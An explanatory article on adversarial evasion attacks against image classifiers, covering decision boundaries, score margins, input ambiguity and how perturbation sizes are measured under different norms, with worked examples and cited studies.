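# Borderline inputs and evasion attacks: why inputs near a decision boundary need smaller perturbations, and how the difference is measured

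## Classifiers, decision boundaries and evasion attacks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In an evasion attack, someone alters the picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a different label. Some pictures need much more alteration than others. The usual explanation is that these pictures lie farther from the border between two labels.

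### From an image to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image each pixel holds one integer from 0 to 255, and in a colour image each pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, uses the example of an 800-by-600 colour photograph, which contains 1,440,000 numbers. Researchers usually divide every value by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and write the grid as one long list. The image is then a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

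The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the score for one class, and each class has its own weights and bias. The Stanford CS231n lecture applies this to a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same arithmetic with other weights and biases gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide shows 61.95, which omits the bias). The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, which is "dog".

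These raw scores are called logits. A neural network also produces one logit per class, but it first passes the list through many layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step between layers. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the correct class has the highest logit for most examples in a large labelled set.

Logits make poor probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to one, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out. The softmax function repairs both faults. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

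pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

An example in the Stanford lecture has logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by the sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The largest, 0.87, is the classifier's confidence in its predicted class.

Softmax keeps the logits in order, so the predicted class is the same with or without it. But the exponential stretches the gaps between them, which, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) notes, pushes the top probability towards 1. The ratio between the two highest probabilities depends only on the difference between the two highest logits, known as the score margin. Here the margin is 1.9, so the ratio is exp(1.9), or about 6.7. Doubling all of a network's logits would not change the predicted class of any image, but it would raise the confidence in this example from 0.87 to 0.98. Confidence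 therefore depends partly on the overall scale of the logits, which is unrelated to how close an image is to another label.

### The decision boundary

Suppose that an image had only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Every possible image is then a point in a square. Let there be two classes, A and B, and let the logit of A exceed the logit of B by

4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3.5.

The classifier returns A where this expression is positive and B where it is negative. The two logits tie where it is zero, and those points form the decision boundary, a straight line across the square.

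Suppose two images both get the label A. The first has pixel values of 0.5 and 0.6, which put A ahead by 0.3 and give a confidence of 57%. The second has pixel values of 0.9 and 0.9, which put A ahead by 2.8 and give a confidence of 94%. Darkening both pixels by 0.05 reduces A's lead by 0.35. The first image then crosses the decision boundary and is labelled B, while the second keeps the label A with a lead of 2.45. To flip the second image, an attacker would have to darken both pixels by more than 0.4.

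With more than two classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. It consists of many pieces, each separating a pair of classes. For a linear classifier, every piece is flat, however many pixels the image has. In the two-pixel example, the less confident image was also the one nearer the boundary. For a deep network, the pieces are curved, and this relation is no longer guaranteed.

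Real images also have far more dimensions than the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why this favours the attacker even when the classifier is linear. Suppose an image has n inputs and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts every input by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by ε × m × n. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 0.002 for two inputs and by 0.78 for 784. No single pixel changes visibly, but all the changes push the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

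### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a classifier but not the classifier itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies evasion as an attack made after training. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. The change to the input is called the perturbation. If the altered input resembles the original but gets a wrong label, it is an adversarial example. Most research limits the size of the perturbation under some norm, a rule that combines many small changes into one number.

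Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Researchers mainly use small, carefully computed perturbations to find out how a classifier behaves in the worst case.

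An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey and history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) illustrate the difference with three classes in a plane. The untargeted attack pushes a blue point into the red region because red is the closest wrong class. The targeted attack must move the same point into the green region, which is further away. A targeted attack can never succeed with a smaller perturbation than the best untargeted attack, so the untargeted attack measures how far an input is from the decision boundary.

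Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's structure and weights and can compute gradients, which show how fast and in which direction the score moves as each pixel changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the scores move. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker can still search along the decision boundary by trial and error, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute classifier, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting images on the target. A failed black-box attack is weaker evidence that an image is hard to attack than a failed white-box attack.

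Adversarial training, the best-known defence, generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, but in an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues it cut a network's error rate on adversarial images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### The image collections

Those digits came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Each image is greyscale and has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, so people can still read a digit after large changes. Experimenters therefore allow larger perturbations on MNIST than on photographs.

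CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the classes do not overlap, and neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks, so the dataset lacks one obvious case between those two classes.

CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10, but divides them into 100 classes of 600. Many of the classes are closely related, such as maple, oak and willow.

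ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and its standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly process these images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

### Where the idea came from

The first evasion attacks targeted spam filters. In 2004 and 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, two groups of researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. The attacker misspelled words that counted against the email or added words that counted in its favour, starting with the words that had the largest weights in the filter.

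*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended this to nonlinear classifiers. Their classifiers gave each sample a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, with the boundary at zero. The attack repeatedly computes the gradient of the score at the current sample and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step takes the sample too far from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the permitted distance. The attack keeps lowering the score past the boundary for as long as the distance limit allows, because Biggio and colleagues reasoned that a slight change to the threshold could easily catch a sample that had only just crossed. In one demonstration, they altered a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7, changing the image by a total of 10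 grey levels at each of 500 steps. The final image only weakly resembled a 7.

Their more practical test used malware in PDF files, where the classifier counted keywords and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Linear classifiers almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to the search method. The output g of their networks ran from 0 to 1, and its gradient contained the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 and only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. Where a network was nearly certain that a file was malicious, the gradient was close to zero, and for many files the descent could not begin. When they added a term that drew the sample towards known legitimate files, the attack got past the networks more often. So for at least some of the confidently classified files, resisting the original attack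 did not show that they were far from the boundary.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples independently, also in 2013, and for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks learn from images, and expected that the smallest change that altered the label would affect the background or the shape of the object. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that would move an image into a chosen class, and the changes they found were almost invisible. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data.

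Biggio's group asked how far a classifier's score could fall within a fixed distance of an input, and Szegedy's group asked how short a distance would change the label. Biggio and Roli argue that the first question is the better test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. They consider the second suited to studying how sensitive a classifier is. Comparing one input with another is a matter of sensitivity, so the shortest distance is the natural quantity to use.

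The two-pixel picture suggests that borderline inputs flip under tiny perturbations while confidently classified ones resist. Whether this is true in general depends on what "borderline" and "resist" mean. An image might count as borderline because it lies near the boundary, because its top two scores are close, or because people cannot agree on what it shows, and an image can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Whether an input resists depends on the size of the perturbation and the method used to search for it. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a type of network that misclassified about 1% of unaltered MNIST digits. When they allowed every pixel to shift by 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Few digits resist a perturbation of that size, so differences between easy and hard inputs show up only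 at smaller sizes.

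## Three ways an input can be borderline

If "borderline" means close to the decision boundary, borderline inputs need smaller perturbations by definition. If it means that the model's two highest class scores are close, or that people disagree about the label, the claim is a prediction about how trained networks behave, and it could be false.

### Borderline by distance

Let ŷ(x) be the class that a classifier predicts for an input x. The boundary distance of x is

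d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) }.

Here δ is a perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size in the chosen norm. The braces contain the sizes of all perturbations that change the prediction, and the infimum, "inf", is the largest number that none of those sizes falls below. A minimum might not exist, because the two top scores only tie on the boundary itself, and for any point just beyond it there is another point closer to the original input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) raise this problem in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* with earlier work that looked for the closest input with a different label. They instead look for the closest "flip point", a point on the boundary where the scores are equal.

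*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula above and also defines d(x) equivalently as the largest radius within which every perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. If one image has a distance of 0.1 and another has a distance of 0.5, some perturbation barely longer than 0.1 changes the prediction for the first, while no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes it for the second. This follows from the definition. Experiments can show how widely distances vary and whether inputs with short distances can be identified with little computation.

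The distance to the boundary depends on the classifier and the norm as well as the image. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, followed a network through 40 rounds of training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The average distance jumped after the first round and then mostly fell, even as the network became more accurate. The pictures stayed the same throughout, so the changes in distance came from changes in the network.

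### Borderline by score

The score margin of an input classified as i is

m(x) = zᵢ(x) − max { zⱼ(x) : j ≠ i },

where z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on are the logits. The literature often just calls this "the margin", and it often calls the boundary distance "the margin" too. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists a third use of the same word, for the distance to the boundary measured in one of the network's hidden layers.

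Low confidence is sometimes used as a substitute for a small score margin, but with more than two classes the two measures can rank inputs differently. For example, a seven-class classifier might give one image probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 for its top two classes, with the other five sharing the remaining 0.01. It might give a second image 0.40 for its top class and 0.10 for each of the other six. The second image has lower confidence but a larger score margin, 1.39 compared with 0.02.

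The score margin and the distance to the boundary are both zero on the boundary. Elsewhere, the distance depends on the margin and on how quickly it shrinks as the input moves. A margin of 6 that shrinks by 60 per unit of distance reaches zero after 0.1 units, while a margin of 2 that shrinks by 4 per unit reaches zero after 0.5. In this example, the input with the larger margin needs a smaller perturbation to flip.

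Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if this never happens, that is, if for any two inputs

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

They proved that the score margin can stand in for the distance exactly when this condition holds. If a classifier is margin-consistent, then for any perturbation budget, some cut-off on the score margin separates the inputs an attacker can flip from those that are safe. If it is not, at least one budget has no such cut-off. Most of the adversarially trained networks they tested came fairly close to meeting the condition, but two CIFAR-10 networks did not.

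A handwritten 8 from MNIST shows what a failure looks like. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that their network labelled this image a 3 with 98% confidence, so the probability of a 3 was at least 49 times that of any other digit. Yet the boundary between 3 and 8 was only 0.16 away. The next nearest boundary, with 5, was at 0.56, and the farthest, with 4, was at 2.16. (These are distances between lists of 100 wavelet coefficients, a compressed description of the image, so they are not comparable with distances in pixels.)

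Confident mistakes like the one on the 8 were common. Of all the mistakes that this network and a second one made on the MNIST training images, more than 73% had a confidence of at least 80%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found the same pattern in a network that classified breast masses as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. On the test set, the average distance to the boundary was 0.022 for its mistakes and 0.103 for its correct answers, while the average confidence was above 99% for both. That comparison rests on only six mistakes, because the network had an accuracy of 94.7% on about 114 test cases. Average confidence also obscures large differences near the top of the scale. In a two-class problem, confidences of 99% and 99.99% correspond to score margins of 4.6 and 9.2.

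Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's work on ships and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 suggests how a network can be confident about an image so near the boundary. They plotted the network's output along the straight line from each image to its closest flip point. The curves for correctly and incorrectly classified images had much the same shape, but the incorrect ones covered a much shorter distance. Confidence started high in both cases and fell faster for the misclassified images.

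*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) uses short adversarial distances to find mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. The method could not work if distance and confidence always agreed. Other papers treat the two as equivalent. Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, describe examples near the decision boundary as "the most uncertain examples". Their boundary is linear and fitted to the features in a hidden layer, so confidence does rise with distance from it, but the same need not hold for distances between images.

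### Borderline by ambiguity

An image is ambiguous if people disagree about its label. More loosely, an image is hard if many models get it wrong. Neither definition refers to the decision boundary of the particular network under attack. The two definitions also differ, since many models can misclassify an image that everyone labels the same way.

An input can be ambiguous for several reasons. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that a 1 and a 7 in MNIST can be indistinguishable. They also mention a well-known ImageNet photograph that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. Both are easy to recognize and either would be a reasonable label, but the dataset allows only one.

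Suppose half of all readers take a pen stroke for a 1 and half take it for a 7. If the training set contains many such strokes, all labeled 1, training will raise their score for 1. The boundary may then end up well to the 7s' side, far from the ambiguous stroke. In the extreme case, a classifier that returned 1 for every image would have no boundary, so even the most ambiguous digit would have an infinite boundary distance.

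Testing whether ambiguous images are easier to attack requires a measure of ambiguity that does not come from the network. Kindermans and Staats built a task that provides such a measure. A program draws a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel image, and the classifier must tell whether the curve crosses itself. Because the program generates every curve from a list of parameters, it can change the parameters slightly, redraw the curve and work out the correct label again. The smallest parameter change found to alter the correct label estimates how close the image is to the true boundary between the two classes. Curves that almost cross themselves, or only just do, are near that boundary.

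They trained a network on 66 million of these images, and it labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard images. Of the images it got wrong, 53% lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of ordinary images. Then they attacked the pixels with perturbations of L2 norm 0.15, which are very hard to see. Accuracy fell to 12.86%, and the attack succeeded on easy and hard images alike. A second network, trained on images with random noise added, was still 92.84% accurate under the same attack. The images it got wrong under attack were about as close to the true boundary as those it got wrong without an attack.

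So an image's ambiguity was a good predictor of whether an attack would succeed against the second network but hardly predicted success against the first, at least at that budget. The attack on the first network succeeded on about 87% of all images, which left little room for hard images to do worse than easy ones. Hard images might still have needed smaller perturbations. Checking this would require measuring each image's distance to the first network's boundary and comparing it with the distance to the true boundary.

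### Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong

The network misread the 8 as a 3 before anyone altered the image. Its distance is either 0.16 or zero, depending on what counts as a successful attack. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions in use.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if the classifier's answer to the altered input differs from | Distance of a misclassified input |
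|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | its answer to the original input | above zero |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of the original input | zero |
| Error region | the true label of the altered input | zero |

The definitions agree if the original answer was correct and the perturbation is too small to change the correct answer. For ambiguous inputs, either assumption can fail. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a stroke as a 1, and a small extra mark turns it into a 7. If the classifier now answers 7, the first two definitions count that as a successful attack, even though 7 is correct. They don't count an answer of 1, which is now wrong.

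The gap can be large, as in a problem analysed by Diochnos and colleagues. The inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 2 bits, but the classifier has learned a rule that requires 20. On average, about 10 of those 20 bits are zero, so turning the classifier's usual "no" into a "yes" takes about 10 changes, and the classifier looks robust by the prediction-change definition. But an attacker never needs more than 3 changes to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong, because setting the 2 bits that matter to 1 normally makes "yes" the correct answer while the classifier still answers "no".

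Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition. But true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, so experimenters mostly choose between the other two definitions. *MMA Training* (2018), which describes a training method that tries to enlarge boundary distances, measures them against the true label, so a misclassified image gets a distance of zero. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) also records zero for misclassified images, records infinity for failed attacks, and reports the median distance.

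How misclassified inputs are counted can decide whether error-prone inputs look like easy targets. Suppose a network misclassifies 30 of 100 ambiguous images and 2 of 100 clear ones. In both groups, every correctly classified image is 0.2 from the decision boundary and every misclassified one is 0.05 from it. If mistakes count as zero, the average distance is 0.14 for the ambiguous group and 0.196 for the clear one. If they count as 0.05, the averages are 0.155 and 0.197. If they are left out, both groups average 0.2, because the ambiguous images that the network got right are no easier to attack than the clear ones it got right.

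The formula for d(x) at the start uses the prediction-change definition, so a misclassified input has a positive boundary distance. This is more informative for comparing inputs than the convention that sets the distance of every misclassified input to zero. Using the prediction-change definition, Mickisch and colleagues showed that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, in both standard and adversarially trained networks. Under the zero-distance convention, this result would have been true by definition. Robust accuracy follows the zero-distance convention, so a misclassified image counts as a failure at every budget, including zero.

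For a misclassified image, however, a short distance to the boundary may mean that the image is easy to correct rather than easy to attack. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that a perturbation may change a wrong answer to the right one. Moving the 8 by 0.16 towards its nearest boundary, for example, takes it to the edge of the correct class. An attacker who wanted a different wrong answer would have to move it at least 0.56, to the boundary with 5. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that for every misclassified MNIST image close to a flip point, the boundary with the correct class was the nearest or tied for nearest.

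A fair test of whether error-prone inputs are easier to attack would use only images that the network classifies correctly, and compare those of kinds it often gets wrong with those of kinds it rarely gets wrong. The first group may be easier to attack. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them, so an image that has only just become correctly classified would still be close to the boundary.

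### Inputs at the same distance

Boundary distance describes only the nearest point of the boundary. Suppose two inputs in a plane are both 0.1 from the boundary. The first is at the centre of a disc of radius 0.1, and everything outside the disc belongs to another class. Around the second, the other class occupies only a wedge that starts 0.1 away and covers 10 of the 360 degrees. An attacker who knows the best direction needs a perturbation of the same length for both. But a perturbation of length 0.2 in a random direction always changes the first input's class, and changes the second's only about once in 36 tries.

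*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) uses cases like these to argue that the shortest distance is not enough to judge robustness against accidents such as measurement errors. Scher and Trügler propose describing the likely errors as a probability distribution and calculating the chance that an error drawn from it leaves the prediction unchanged. By this measure, an input with the wrong class nearby in a few directions can be as safe as one with the wrong class farther off in many directions. If the errors are larger in one direction than in others, two inputs beside the same straight stretch of boundary can also differ in safety, depending on whether the large errors point towards the boundary.

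Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a dataset of iris flowers and one of radar signals from the ionosphere, drawing 10,000 random perturbations for each test input. The two rankings of the inputs partly differed, and how closely they matched depended on the assumed size of the errors. Both datasets are small, with at most 32 numbers per input. They say that the sampling would break down for inputs with many dimensions, which rules out most images.

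Random perturbations are an inefficient way to push an image across a decision boundary, even a perfectly flat one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so typically only about 1/√3072 of a random perturbation's length, or one part in 55, lies along the shortest route to the boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that, in tests on pairs of classes such as cats and aeroplanes, random perturbations five times as long as a known adversarial one typically changed the classification of fewer than 5% of the images. A flat boundary would produce the same result, so the result doesn't show that the wrong class occupies only a thin wedge.

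Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined the neighbourhoods of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images more directly. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly as they added directions, and in most cases the boundary also stayed close between them. An attacker therefore has many good directions to choose from, though 50 directions are few compared with the image's 3,072 dimensions. The results are incomplete because the researchers excluded boundary points that were not valid images, which removed up to 60% of the directions they sampled for the standard network.

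Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measure how common successful perturbations are. They fix the budget, pick a random direction, and find the smallest angle by which an attacker must turn away from it to succeed. The average angle over many directions is the input's "adversarial sparsity", and a high value means that successful perturbations are rare. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5 in the L2 norm, the average sparsity was 0.180 for a standard network and 0.553 for an adversarially trained one of the same design. Both averages cover only inputs that the attack could flip, so all of these inputs would count as failures under robust accuracy. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that if the successful perturbations fill one whole side of the neighbourhood, the directions on the opposite side raise the average and make these perturbations seem rarer than they are.

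## How the size of a perturbation is counted

A distance to the decision boundary means little without its norm and units. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with a perturbation limit of 0.25, and Olivier and Raj attacked CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 0.5. The first attack allowed much larger perturbations, because each of the 784 pixels could change by 0.25, giving a Euclidean length of up to 7. The second attack limited the Euclidean length itself to 0.5.

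### The three measures

A perturbation δ is a list of changes δ₁ to δₙ, one for each number in the image. Its size is usually one of the following:

- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean length
- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), the largest single change
- Pixel count, or L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of changes that are not zero

The pixel count is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. Some papers also use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

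In the earlier two-pixel example, class A led class B by 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3.5, so the lead was 0.3 for the image with pixel values 0.5 and 0.6. The shortest L2 perturbation that removes this lead darkens the first pixel by 0.048 and the second by 0.036, so its length is 0.06. It changes the first pixel more because that pixel has the larger weight. The smallest L-infinity perturbation darkens each pixel by 0.043. The smallest number of pixels that must change is one, since darkening the first pixel by 0.075 is enough.

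For the other image, with both pixels at 0.9, the L2 and L-infinity distances are 0.56 and 0.4, more than nine times as large. The pixel count is still one, because darkening the first pixel by 0.7 removes the lead. Pixel counts are whole numbers and don't measure how much each pixel changes, so inputs with very different L2 and L-infinity distances can have the same count.

The minimal perturbation of a real image is faint and uneven under the L2 norm, faint but spread over nearly every pixel under the L-infinity norm, and strong but confined to a few pixels under the pixel count. Biggio and Roli compare the first two to a slight blur and the third to salt-and-pepper noise.

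Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest perturbation of each kind on standard networks. For each image, they tried to make the network choose each of many wrong classes, and kept the result for the easiest class. The table gives the average perturbation sizes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last row, calculated from the row above it, gives the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the L-infinity amount.

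| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered | 8.5 of 784 | 5.9 of 1,024 | 48 of 89,401 |
| L2 norm | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L2 norm of an even change | 3.6 | 0.51 | 2.1 |

The shortest L2 perturbations were far shorter than the evenly spread ones, so they must have concentrated the change on the values that mattered most. On digits, the changes to a few pixels were visible, while almost all of the L2 changes were not. The CIFAR-10 averages are somewhat too low to compare with those for other datasets, because the network was only 80% accurate and images it already misclassified count as zero.

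### Units and conventions

Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, while *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) uses values from 0 to 255. Converting from the first scale to the second multiplies L2 and L-infinity norms by 255 but does not change the number of altered pixels. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale.

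Papers don't always state the pixel scale, but readers can often infer it from the size of the numbers. Biggio and Roli report that changes to pictures of a laundry detergent became barely visible at L2 norms above 150 to 200. On the 0–1 scale, a perturbation that large would badly distort any ordinary photograph, so the figures must refer to the 0–255 scale. They correspond to about 0.6 to 0.8 on the 0–1 scale.

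A third scale comes from normalisation. Many networks subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.031 becomes about 0.125. When the three channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts an L2 norm between the original and normalised scales.

The number of changed pixels depends on how colour channels are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes. JSMA, an older attack that they compare with theirs, counts each channel separately, so recolouring one pixel can count as three changes. The maximum count for a CIFAR-10 image is 1,024 under the first convention and 3,072 under the second.

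An altered image must also remain valid, with every value between 0 and 1, and this can increase the distance to the boundary. Suppose the two-pixel image has values of 0.95 and 0. Class A again leads by 0.3, but the second pixel is already black, so only the first can darken. It must darken by 0.075, which raises the L-infinity distance from 0.043 to 0.075 and the L2 distance from 0.06 to 0.075. Two images with the same score margin under the same linear classifier can therefore lie at different distances from the boundary.

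Finally, image files store whole grey levels. Carlini and Wagner let values vary continuously during the search, round them afterwards, and repair the attack if rounding has made it fail. Their average L-infinity distance on ImageNet, 0.004, is about one grey level, the smallest change that a file can hold. Nearly all of those images would have the same distance if it were measured in whole levels, so continuous values are better for telling them apart.

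### Converting between norms

If a perturbation changes k of an image's n values, then

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖∞ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

The first inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change, and the second holds because none of the k squares is larger than the square of the largest change.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same L2 norm, √3 or about 1.73, because all three channels change from 0 to 1.

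Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the reference budgets for a widely used set of attacks. For CIFAR-10 they are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, 0.5 in the L2 norm and 12 in the L1 norm. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. That budget allows a change of 8/255 in only about 254 values, or a change of 2.3/255 in all of them. But it also allows a change of 0.4 in one value, nearly 13 times the L-infinity limit. Neither the L2 nor the L-infinity budget contains the other, so a network's robust accuracy under one does not bound its robust accuracy under the other.

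For ImageNet, the corresponding budgets are 4/255, 3.0 and 40. At 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 norm of about 6.1, roughly twice the L2 budget. The L2 budget is six times the CIFAR-10 budget, but the images have 49 times as many values. Spread evenly, the L2 budget allows a change of only about 2/255 per value.

The inequalities carry over to boundary distances. For any input,

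d∞ ≤ d₂ ≤ √n · d∞,

where d∞ and d₂ are its distances in the two norms. An attacker who knows a perturbation of L-infinity size 0.01 for a CIFAR-10 image also has one with an L2 norm of at most 0.55. The true L2 distance could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.55. That range is wide enough for two images to change places when the norm changes.

### Cheap in one norm, costly in another

Consider two images in which every value is 0.5 and the score margin is 0.4. Near the first image, the margin depends on a single value and falls by 1 per unit of change in it. Near the second, it depends equally on 100 values and falls by 0.1 per unit of change in each. These are the smallest perturbations that bring the top two scores level:

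| | One sensitive value | 100 weakly sensitive values |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Values altered | 1 | 8 |

Which of two images is easier to flip can depend on how the perturbation is measured. Suppose an attacker can flip the first image's label by changing one value by some amount, and the second's by changing 100 values by a tenth of that amount each. The two perturbations are the same size in the L2 norm. In the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value, the second image needs a perturbation one-tenth the size. By the number of altered values, the first image is easier to flip because it needs only one change.

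Training affects which kind of perturbation fools a network more easily. Scionis and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity perturbations and another trained against L1 perturbations. At the L-infinity budget, the L-infinity-trained network still classified about 67% of images correctly and the L1-trained network about 36%. At the L1 budget, the figures were about 8% and 52%. The ranking reversed even though both networks faced the same budgets, so a generous L1 budget cannot explain the reversal, although it might explain the drop from 67% to 8%.

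Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that such a trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, the two classes lie on two spheres with the same centre. The safest boundary in the L2 norm is a third sphere halfway between them. The safest boundary in the L-infinity norm runs much closer to the inner sphere in places. Just above the top of the inner sphere, for example, a small change to every coordinate adds up to a long diagonal move that reaches the outer sphere. With radii of 1 and 2 and about 100 dimensions, this boundary passes only 0.15 above the top, compared with 0.5 for the halfway sphere. An L2 attacker who starts at the top therefore needs a perturbation less than a third as large, and the distance to the boundary shrinks further as dimensions are added.

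Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to reinterpret a result from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. That paper reported that a network trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations had an accuracy of 35% under L2 attacks and 0% under pixel-count attacks, and attributed this to overfitting. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the network had learned the boundary it was trained to learn. The proof makes this explanation plausible but does not establish it, because real digits do not lie on concentric spheres.

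### Counting changed words

A simple spam filter represents an email as a list of zeros and ones that record which words it contains. Adding or removing a word changes one entry by 1. Any set of these edits has an L-infinity norm of 1, and k edits have an L2 norm of √k, so perturbations differ in size only by the number of edits, which is the L0 norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore suggest paying more attention to L0 than to L-infinity for such inputs.

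The contrast between one sensitive value and many weak ones also applies to spam filters, because spammers changed the most heavily weighted words first. Biggio and Roli describe early defences that spread the weight more evenly across words, so that attackers had to change more of them.

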